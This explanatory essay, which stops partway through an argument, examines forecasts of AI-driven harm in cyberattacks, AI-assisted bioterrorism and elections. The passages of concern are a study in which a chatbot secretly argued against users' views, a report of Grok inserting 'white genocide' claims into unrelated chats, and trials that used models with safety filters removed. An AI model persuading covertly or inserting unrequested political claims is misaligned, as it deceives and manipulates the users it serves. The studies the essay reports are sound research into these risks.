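In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months rather than years. Software makers were soon issuing patches at record rates. By early November, major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. These figures come from Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who credited AI with finding and fixing flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The British government extended a planned four-week trial of AI on its own networks, after which it found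 hundreds of possible security problems.

AI developers also tried to give defenders a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and offered it first to companies and open-source developers responsible for widely used software. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the versions the company released in November, which share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and security organisations can apply for Mythos.

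In the exposure model, releasing an AI model to defenders first reduces *p* without changing *a*. The advantage lasts until attackers get a comparable model. The best publicly downloadable models are some months behind the best restricted ones, so a company that installs updates within a month can benefit from the head start, but a company running software that no longer receives updates does not.

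The Chinese company Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and a developer cannot control access to a model that people run on their own computers. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement.

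On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the details and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Both companies had already planned to switch to post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and are unaffected by the new weaknesses. They moved the switch forward to the first half of 2027, although the weaknesses had not yet caused any known harm. Switching early cannot protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored. If others follow and nothing bad happens, some people will probably conclude that the warning was exaggerated.

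### The rise in attacks

Even so, on 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers had combined cheap open models, or illegally resold access to other models, with software that security professionals had built to test their clients' defences. This was the reverse of fuzzing, where defenders had made good use of a tool that could also help attackers.

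NCSC found that the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses. The attacks were faster, cheaper, more thorough and more persistent, but good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This limits how much Garfinkel and Dafoe's model can explain about 2026, because it counts flaws that defenders have not found. Most of the harm NCSC saw came from weaknesses that defenders could already have fixed, and the exposure model is more useful for those.

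The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned on 5 December that largely automated campaigns had been hitting organisations worldwide, including governments and police forces, since at least October. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that the US federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, though neither agency gave a number.

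According to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate in October was about eight times the spring rate, and many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

Counts like this one mix several things together:

reported breaches = attacks × share that succeed × share that victims notice × share that victims report

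Suppose there are 10,000 attacks, a tenth of them succeed, and victims notice 40% of the breaches and report every one they notice. The regulator receives 400 reports. If attacks double and victims start noticing 60% of breaches, it receives 1,200, so reports triple although attacks only double. Something like this may have happened in 2026, because the NCSC described the new tools as noisy and easy to detect. If attackers make the tools harder to detect, reports could fall while breaches rise.

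Other explanations are less convincing for the whole increase in the Japanese figures. Japanese companies have had to report serious breaches since 2022, so a new legal duty doesn't explain the jump in the middle of 2026. Publicity about AI attacks may have made companies look harder, and a break-in at one supplier can lead to reports from many of its customers. But companies would have to be much more vigilant to multiply reports by eight, so a large part of the increase was probably real.

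It is less certain how much of the increase AI caused. NCSC's "marked rise" refers to AI-assisted attacks, which could become more common simply because criminals who used to work by hand had switched tools. The Japanese count avoids this problem because it includes breaches of every kind, but it does not separate out those that involved AI. Together they make a reasonable case that AI increased the total, though neither allows an estimate of how much. Computer outages are also not always caused by attacks. Skinner notes that officials attributed most of a series of American outages that autumn to technical faults.

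The timing of the official statements suggests that the data lag too. In late September, attacks had not risen to match the record patching. On 3 November, officials still saw no matching increase in the exploitation of software flaws, but Horne warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in the coming months. Three weeks later, NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had been increasing since September. These statements may not conflict, because attackers can use stolen passwords instead of software flaws. But anyone who concluded in October that defenders had kept up would have been relying on incomplete information.

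### Who adapted slowly, and why

Software makers reacted within months, but many of their customers did not. A software company can use AI to find a flaw, write a fix and publish it, but the fix protects customers only once they install it. The NCSC's annual review, as reported by Martin, found that even hackers linked to foreign states often got in through flaws that already had a patch. Attackers can also learn of a flaw from its published patch, so faster patching by software makers may leave customers who ignore updates worse off.

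Part of the explanation is cost. Horne said organisations had "got away with doing tech on the cheap", by running systems that their makers no longer supported and delaying upgrades. Ollie Whitehouse, NCSC's chief technology officer, wrote in 2025 that people knew how to build secure products but had too little commercial incentive to do so. Customers and suppliers also bear some of the cost of a breach, so a company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on prevention. The British government announced in autumn 2026 that it would consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by their insecure products, but any resulting law would come well after this year's attacks.

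Defenders also find it harder than attackers to let AI act on its own. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gave the reasons in a September blog post that Martin summarises. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal of success because it either gets in or it doesn't, while a defender's AI often gets no clear signal that its action worked. An attacker also loses little if an attack fails, but a bad defensive change can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each step and answer for it.

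These reasons will remain as models improve, although some will matter less. A more reliable model makes fewer harmful changes, but a company still needs someone to take responsibility for them. Chismon recommended starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising intelligence for human analysts, and wrote that organisations could not simply wait for automated defence to protect them. The NCSC is spending £60 million on the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents, which will concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks.

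Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. NCSC predicted in its annual review that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they control the systems and can monitor and change them, but warned that they would have to invest to realise it. Both views can be right if defenders have the advantage in the long run but take years to use it. Most of the harm would then depend on how long defenders take to adjust, and NCSC has not published an estimate of that.

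Its newer forecasts look ahead to 2028. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports the agency's view that by then attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale. This assumes that much of that technology will still be running with its flaws unrepaired. The assumption is fairly safe over two years because hospitals, factories and power companies often keep their equipment for decades, though it would be a poor one over a generation.

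## Forecasts of AI-assisted biological attacks

Terrorists have used biological weapons so rarely that forecasters have almost no record to work from, so they rely on experts' judgement about each step an attacker would have to take. An expert who estimates one step has to assume something about the others, and the simplest assumption is that nobody changes what they do. The US government based an official assessment on that assumption years before chatbots became a concern.

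### Attackers who can see the defences

In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 disease agents by risk to guide spending on biodefence. It used an event tree, a diagram that branches at every step from the decision to attack through to the number of casualties. Dozens of weapons experts supplied probabilities for the branches, including how likely terrorists were to choose each agent and target, and the model multiplied these probabilities.

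DHS asked an outside committee of scientists to review the work. Their report, the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008), criticised models far more detailed than the data could support and mathematical mistakes that had corrupted results. In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five members of the committee, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), explained a more basic objection. The experts had estimated terrorists' choices as they would the chance of an earthquake or a reactor failure, but terrorists choose whatever best serves their goals given the defences they can see.

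Suppose an attacker will strike either a theatre, where 1,000 people would be hurt, or a museum, where 800 would. Experts put the chances at 60% for the theatre and 40% for the museum. The government can protect the theatre heavily or spread the same money over both buildings.

| | Hurt if theatre attacked | Hurt if museum attacked | Forecast with fixed 60/40 chances | Attacker picks the worst outcome |
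|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1,000 | 800 | 920 | 1,000 |
| Protect the theatre | 100 | 800 | 380 | 800 |
| Protect both partly | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

Protecting the theatre spares only 200 people, because an attacker who sees the guards goes to the museum instead. A forecast that holds the chance of an attack on each building fixed puts the figure at 540. It also leads to the wrong plan, because partially protecting both buildings spares 400. The error is smaller if the attacker cannot tell which building has guards, and the forecast can underestimate the benefit if the guards make the attacker give up altogether.

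Parnell and colleagues also argued that the department's method would have led it to dismiss the attacks of 11 September 2001, since multiplying the small chances of that target and that weapon gives a tiny number. This argument is weaker, because any single plan is unlikely in advance and a risk assessment is supposed to add up many of them. The more serious problem is that the chances stay fixed when defences change, so a government cannot use the assessment to estimate what its spending would achieve. The committee unanimously judged the assessment unsuitable for managing risk.

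The committee proposed three techniques that calculate the attacker's best choice instead of asking experts to estimate its probability. Later work of this kind is called adversarial risk analysis. In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, the Department of Homeland Security promised only to incorporate whatever was credible and substantiated. Parnell and colleagues thought that the department's refined 2008 assessment had the same faults.

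### An attack by the end of 2013

In December 2008, a US commission led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent forecast that unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. The commission repeated the forecast to President Obama in January 2010, along with its view that the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear (Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, 2010).

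This forecast allowed for reactions. Government Technology quotes Talent as saying that the risk was growing "because the enemy is adapting", despite defenders' progress. The forecast was also conditional, and Talent restated it in *How to prevent terrorists from using weapons of mass destruction* as holding "on the current trajectory". The Arms Control Association reported that the world's media picked up the prediction immediately and that Henry Sokolski, a member of the commission, criticised it.

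No terrorist group carried out a mass-casualty biological or nuclear attack by the end of 2013. That April, someone mailed letters containing the poison ricin to Obama and a senator, but nobody was hurt. The commission probably overestimated how many groups were both willing and able to attack. Decisive action is not a convincing explanation, because in 2010 the commission itself gave the government an F for its readiness to respond to a biological attack. Still, "more likely than not" can mean 51%, and forecasts made at 51% should be wrong almost half the time, so one wrong forecast is weak evidence of poor judgment.

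### What uplift studies hold constant

Forecasts about AI and biology usually start from *uplift*, how much better people do a task with AI help than without it. An uplift study changes one term in a longer calculation:

attacks = people who try × chance that an attempt would work × chance that nobody stops it

The study compares the middle term with and without AI. The comparison group normally has internet access, because early sceptics argued that chatbots only repeat what a search engine can find. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risks, disagrees with the sceptics. In Transformer's article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he says there is "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting a combined answer and finding the pieces separately.

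The first large studies tested how well people could plan an attack on paper. In an exercise published by the research organisation RAND in January 2024, twelve teams of three played attackers and had seven weeks to write a plan. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had a chatbot. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. With so few teams, the exercise could have missed a moderate effect, and its chatbots are now long out of date. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review from the end of 2024, described the field as at an early stage and often speculative.

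Tests of the models were more alarming. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. This kind of troubleshooting was supposed to be practical knowledge that people acquire at the bench and rarely write down, so the result removed one reason for thinking that AI could not help novices much. But the test measures how well a model answers questions that experts have worded carefully. A novice may not know what to ask, and may not notice when the answer is wrong.

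Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices in a real laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on harmless tasks that stand in for those needed to build a virus.

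Five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%) and four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within what chance would produce. More AI users succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. AI users also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

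The trial was too small, given the success rates it found. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models don't have a very large effect when beginners use them, but it does little to rule out a moderate effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that some of what a beginner needs is easier to learn by watching.

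Active Site held many things constant, some of which made success easier than it would be for a real attacker and some of which made it harder. It supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and it used models with their safety filters switched off. But participants could not ask another person for help or study at home, and they had to stop after eight weeks, while a determined group could take years. Models have also improved greatly since then, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

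### From uplift to attacks

Neither kind of result forecasts attacks, because the other two terms can change. Suppose that over some period 100 people try, 1% of attempts would work, and the authorities stop half of those. The expected number of attacks is 0.5. If AI triples the chance of success to 3% and the authorities respond by stopping 90%, the expected number falls to 0.3 despite the uplift. If instead AI gives no uplift and the authorities still stop half, but publicity about AI persuades another 100 people to try, the expected number doubles to 1.

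The second case depends on what people believe about AI, which can differ from what AI does for them. Over the eight weeks of the trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people, including experts and *superforecasters* (people with a record of accurate predictions), to predict the trial's result. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%, although with groups this small the differences could be due to chance.

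The same people estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. After they saw the trial's result, their median estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked them to suppose that a repeat in 2026 found that AI raised success from 5% to 25%. Their median estimate was then 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in success roughly doubled their initial estimate. For a repeat in which half the participants succeeded, the median was 1.3%.

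The forecast risk could rise more slowly than novices' skill even if the forecasters expected no response from defenders, because "human-caused" also includes laboratory accidents and attacks by people who are already experts. Suppose accidents and experts account for 0.2 points of the original 0.3%, and novices for 0.1. If novices become five times as successful and nobody responds, the total is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7%. If they become ten times as successful, it is 1.2%, close to the forecasters' 1.3%. The forecasters may still have expected defenders to respond.

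### Putting the safeguards in the question

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about reactions directly in an earlier study. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025, summarises the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 59% said they knew both biosecurity and laboratory work, and 78% had doctorates. Respondents estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, first as things stood and then under thirteen assumptions about what AI could do.

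| Condition | Experts' median annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards in the last row, AI companies would keep their most advanced models proprietary, so nobody could download them, and protect them against *jailbreaking*, the use of tricks to get around a model's restrictions. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders and customers. Taken at face value, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk and the safeguards remove 0.85 points, so the reaction cancels about nine tenths of the direct effect.

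This question is much better than one about AI alone, but it still leaves out how likely governments and companies are to adopt the safeguards. Someone who accepts the experts' medians and gives adoption a 50% chance would put the risk in that world at about 0.8%, halfway between the last two rows. The answers are also rough. In the institute's later survey, the middle half of forecasts for a similar risk ran from 0.005% to 1%. That 200-fold range is far larger than the fivefold effect of AI in the median forecast.

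The first capability condition was met almost at once. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the institute and SecureBio found that o3 already matched a top team of virologists in April 2025, although the median respondent had not expected this until after 2030. TIME's *In the Loop* (2025) therefore reported that human-caused pandemics could now be "five times more likely" than a year earlier.

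That follows only if passing the test itself caused the extra risk. An expert who imagines AI passing by early 2026 also imagines unexpectedly fast progress in general, and may raise the estimate for that reason. When Parry and colleagues surveyed their 77 forecasters, months after o3 had passed, the median risk was again 0.3%. It would have been near 1.5% if people had applied the earlier conditional forecast. The second group was a different mix of people, and some may not have known about o3, but others had probably decided that a high score on the test meant less than the first group had assumed.

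### Which safeguards exist in late 2026

The United States now requires some DNA orders to be screened. The White House issued the policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline set by an executive order. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious requests. A government standards agency will test the screening software, and researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

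The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and it leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and other customers may screen everyone, but they are not required to. Two bills in Congress would close this gap, but neither had become law when NTI published its article on 12 November. The older rules, set out in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, also applied only to federally funded research and relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. In June 2026, scientists and former officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

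Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on rules, according to Hopkins (2026) in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Hopkins suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep access to American customers. That would help, but it would not yet amount to the legal requirement across major economies that the forecasters had to imagine.

Partial screening raises the same difficulty as the theatre and the museum. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that also helped pay for the Active Site trial. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If an attacker picked a supplier at random, and those that screen caught 90% of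 dangerous orders, screening would stop about 72% of attempts. An attacker who knew which suppliers did not screen could order from one of them and avoid screening completely. Monrad and colleagues therefore include a third goal, that policies and public statements leave attackers unsure which suppliers would let an order through.

Limits on AI models are also incomplete. The leading American companies filter dangerous biology questions, which is why Active Site had to arrange for models without filters. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has safeguards for biology as well as hacking. But no government requires the most advanced models to stay proprietary. Downloadable models trail them by only months, so a downloadable model with o3's April 2025 level of virology knowledge has probably existed for some time, unless its developers deliberately removed that knowledge.

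The world in late 2026 therefore matches neither of the last two rows of the table. The safeguards are incomplete, but there is no evidence that AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. In the only large trial, which used models now more than a year old, about one novice in twenty completed a simpler set of tasks.

### How much time there is to learn

Some analysts think forecasts should not start from capability. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cites a US intelligence official who told Congress in 2006 that the important questions concerned the intentions and abilities of actual adversaries. He warned that "focusing on technology alone" leads people to imagine nightmares with no basis in reality. The failed forecast for 2013 supports his view, and so does the history of Aum Shinrikyo. This Japanese religious group had money and trained scientists, but it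 failed when it tried to use biological weapons in the early 1990s, and it killed people with nerve gas instead. Attackers also need time to obtain materials and test methods, and the police or intelligence services may notice them while they do so.

Yet this argument has its own held-constant assumption. If attackers have failed mainly for lack of skill, a technology that supplies skill removes the reason for expecting them to go on failing. The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 came, the FBI concluded, from a scientist at an army laboratory, someone who already had the skill. The record can't separate groups that lacked ability from the much larger number of people who never wanted to kill at random, and AI would change the prospects only of the first. (In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, the attacker is an AI, and human skill hardly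 matters.)

Defenders may also have little chance to correct their mistakes. Companies can learn from thousands of small cyberattacks, but an epidemic that kills 100,000 people may come without smaller ones before it. If the annual risk of such an epidemic is 0.3%, there is a 97% chance of ten years without one. If the risk is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. Ten years without such an epidemic would therefore be weak evidence for the lower estimate, and a government that took them as proof of adequate defences could be badly wrong.

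The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asks about catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity. Its forecasters agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen next, with some expecting smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a catastrophe on that scale. This is possible, but only if a smaller disaster is serious enough to force lawmakers to act and happens early enough for the laws to help.

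The response to a warning that harms nobody can be slow, as DNA screening shows. In 2002 scientists announced that they had made poliovirus from chemicals. In *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace the series of reactive steps that companies and the federal government then took. By the mid-2000s, private groups had developed screening software for voluntary use. The first American rules to combine independent testing of that software with penalties for buyers will be fully in force about 25 years after the poliovirus experiment, and they will apply only to people who take federal money.

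## Forecasts that AI fakes and persuasion would decide elections

Elections happen every year, so forecasts about them can be checked much sooner than forecasts of epidemics. Almost three billion people were due to vote around 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum (2024), which runs the annual meeting in Davos, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk facing the world over the next two years. It attributed much of this concern to AI, which could help bad actors "flood global information systems with false narratives". Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, worried about *deepfakes*, realistic but fabricated video, images or audio. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* quotes her calling deepfakes of politicians "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote.

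The same article reports that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, later found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results. Voters, platforms and governments did react, which may explain part of this finding, but factors that predate AI explain most of it.

The forecasts are hard to score. According to IISD's *Misinformation, Polarization Among Top Short-Term Risks*, the Forum's ranking came from a survey in which 1,490 experts rated how severe risks were, so it gave no probability that any of them would happen. It also covered all misinformation, with or without AI. In August 2024, Berkeley professor Hany Farid contributed to a debate titled *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (Farid and McIsaac, 2024). He wrote that such misinformation "will definitely impact" the election but that nobody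 knew by how much, a forecast that a single changed vote would make true.

### From a cheap fake to a changed vote

Most of the warnings relied on the same chain of reasoning. AI makes fakes cheaper, so people make more of them, more voters are deceived, and votes change. As a formula,

votes changed = fakes × viewers per fake × share of viewers deceived × share of those who change their vote

AI increases the number of fakes, and more realistic fakes may deceive a larger share of viewers. If everything else stays the same, ten times as many fakes change ten times as many votes.

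The money AI saved turned out to matter little. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases of AI use in the 2024 elections that the magazine WIRED had collected. They report that 39 involved no intent to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. They estimated that making a fake similar to any of the other 39 without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

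The best-known American case was a recorded phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. A street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. A human impersonator would have cost more, but the difference is trivial for anyone trying to swing a national election. (It is less trivial for someone who wants 10,000 different fakes, since saving $300 on each comes to $3 million.)

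The predicted surge in fakes did not happen either. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a count of misinformation about the 2024 US election in which *cheap fakes*, such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video, were seven times as common as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh they were over 20 times as common. At the US ratio, AI accounts for one fake in eight, so without AI there would have been at most 12.5% fewer fakes, and the reduction would be smaller if some of the fakers had used older methods instead. These counts include only what people noticed and don't measure how many voters saw each item. Another database of election deepfakes had 133 entries, so WIRED's list was certainly incomplete. The gaps are probably largest in local races, which few journalists cover. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes researchers who set out to collect material directly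 from campaigns for this reason.

More fakes would not necessarily have found more viewers. In *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), a review of the evidence, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that attention is the main bottleneck, because a fake has no effect until somebody sees it and voters already get more political messages than they can read. But more fakes could still raise the share of what voters read that is false. Simon and Altay argue more convincingly that most people get their political news from a few sources they trust, which have little to gain from publishing fakes. The people who see the most false content tend to seek it out and usually agree with it already.

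Changing a vote is harder still. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal effect. But a fake can do harm without changing anyone's mind if it keeps people at home, as the New Hampshire call was meant to do. That call went to as many as 20,000 voters, and nobody knows how many believed it.

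AI may have had more influence where it wasn't used to deceive people. In Indonesia, AI-generated cartoon avatars made Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, look likeable, and he won the presidency. Kapoor and Narayanan note that such cartoons would have been cheap to draw by hand.

### What was already there, and what changed

Limited attention, party loyalty and distrust of strangers' claims all existed before AI, so forecasters should have included them in their estimates of its direct effect. Doing so did not require predicting how people would react to AI. Similarly, people who predicted that AI would replace radiologists should have accounted for the laws that already required a physician to read scans.

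People also reacted. The political consultant behind the New Hampshire call faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the trick on a scale that drew similar attention. Late in the US campaign, Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering many election questions. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it to promote people rather than attack them, because they feared legal trouble and damage to their reputations.

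These reactions probably explain only a small part of the miss. People who avoided deepfakes for fear of punishment could still have tried to deceive voters with fakes made without AI. Many people did use such fakes, and there is still no sign that they decided a national election. Some of the most widespread falsehoods of the US campaign needed no fake. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, told PolitiFact that AI did not drive the invented stories about pet-eating or the false claims about hurricane relief. The World Economic Forum may therefore have been right to worry about misinformation but wrong about what would spread it.

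Political deepfakes can also matter without changing votes. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist who tracks them, thought they had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties.

### The liar's dividend

The problem gets worse once people know that fakes are easy to make, because a politician can then dismiss real evidence as fake and hope to be believed. Researchers call this benefit to the politician the *liar's dividend*. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had faked a photograph of a crowd greeting her plane. The Atlantic Council (2024), an American think tank, pointed out that thousands of people had seen the crowd and that journalists had taken their own pictures. Supporters of the claim noted that the side of the plane did not reflect the crowd, but the plane was angled away from the crowd.

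The liar's dividend depends on what share of damaging clips voters believe are fake. Suppose a voter cannot tell real clips from fake ones and believes that two in every 100 damaging clips are fake. The voter should be 98% confident that a clip of a candidate taking a bribe is real. If warnings persuade the voter that 40 in every 100 are fake, that confidence falls to 60%, even if the true number is still two. Forecasts that fakes will be common can therefore help dishonest politicians even if fakes stay rare.

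For *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of real scandals, followed by different responses from the politician involved. Politicians kept more support by falsely calling the story misinformation than by apologising or staying silent. These false claims worked against written reports but largely failed against video. They did not reduce participants' general trust in the media.

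The result for video is the most likely to be out of date, because the experiments came before convincing AI video was widely available. If viewers come to doubt video as readily as text, politicians will be able to deny both. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people were good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. General warnings to be suspicious could make that scepticism worse. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that this had become a common concern among experts by September 2026.

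### When nobody argues back

A chatbot can also change minds by arguing, without faking anything. Simon and Altay wrote in 2025 that language models were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that leading models are more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing.

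Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. Compared with a non-political chat, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Many of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they were still less persuasive than the AI.

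The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinion moved, and it hardly mattered whether the claims were true. This is evidence against the idea, made plausible by earlier experiments, that chatbots persuade mainly when the facts support them.

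Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether people would act on what they heard. Each participant could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the AI had no detectable effect on a new donation.

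All of these participants had agreed to a conversation in which someone would try to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot that could search the web and write code, and paid American voters to use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to different versions for eight more weeks. One group's version had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

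The single open conversation shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted it by 1 point, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7. On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, the open conversation's effect was 0.36 standard deviations and the covert effect was 0.034, just large enough to distinguish from zero.

Part of the reason is that people seldom encountered the covert arguments. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks only a third of the group had come across it, so the researchers added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. 40% still never encountered it.

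Low exposure does not explain the whole difference. The covert instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If hearing it had been as persuasive as the open conversation, the average effect would have been

0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18

standard deviations, which is about five times what the researchers found. A passing mention in a chat about household bills is much weaker than a sustained argument. The covert conversations contained a median of 54 words about basic income, and the open one had 212.

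Velez and colleagues deliberately restrained their chatbot, so a company willing to push harder might have a larger effect. But users rated even this restrained version as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok started inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed quickly.

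### From 21 points to an election result

Multiplying 21 points by the number of voters would be a mistake. For example, a country could have 10 million voters and a campaign whose AI is as persuasive as the one in the open conversation.

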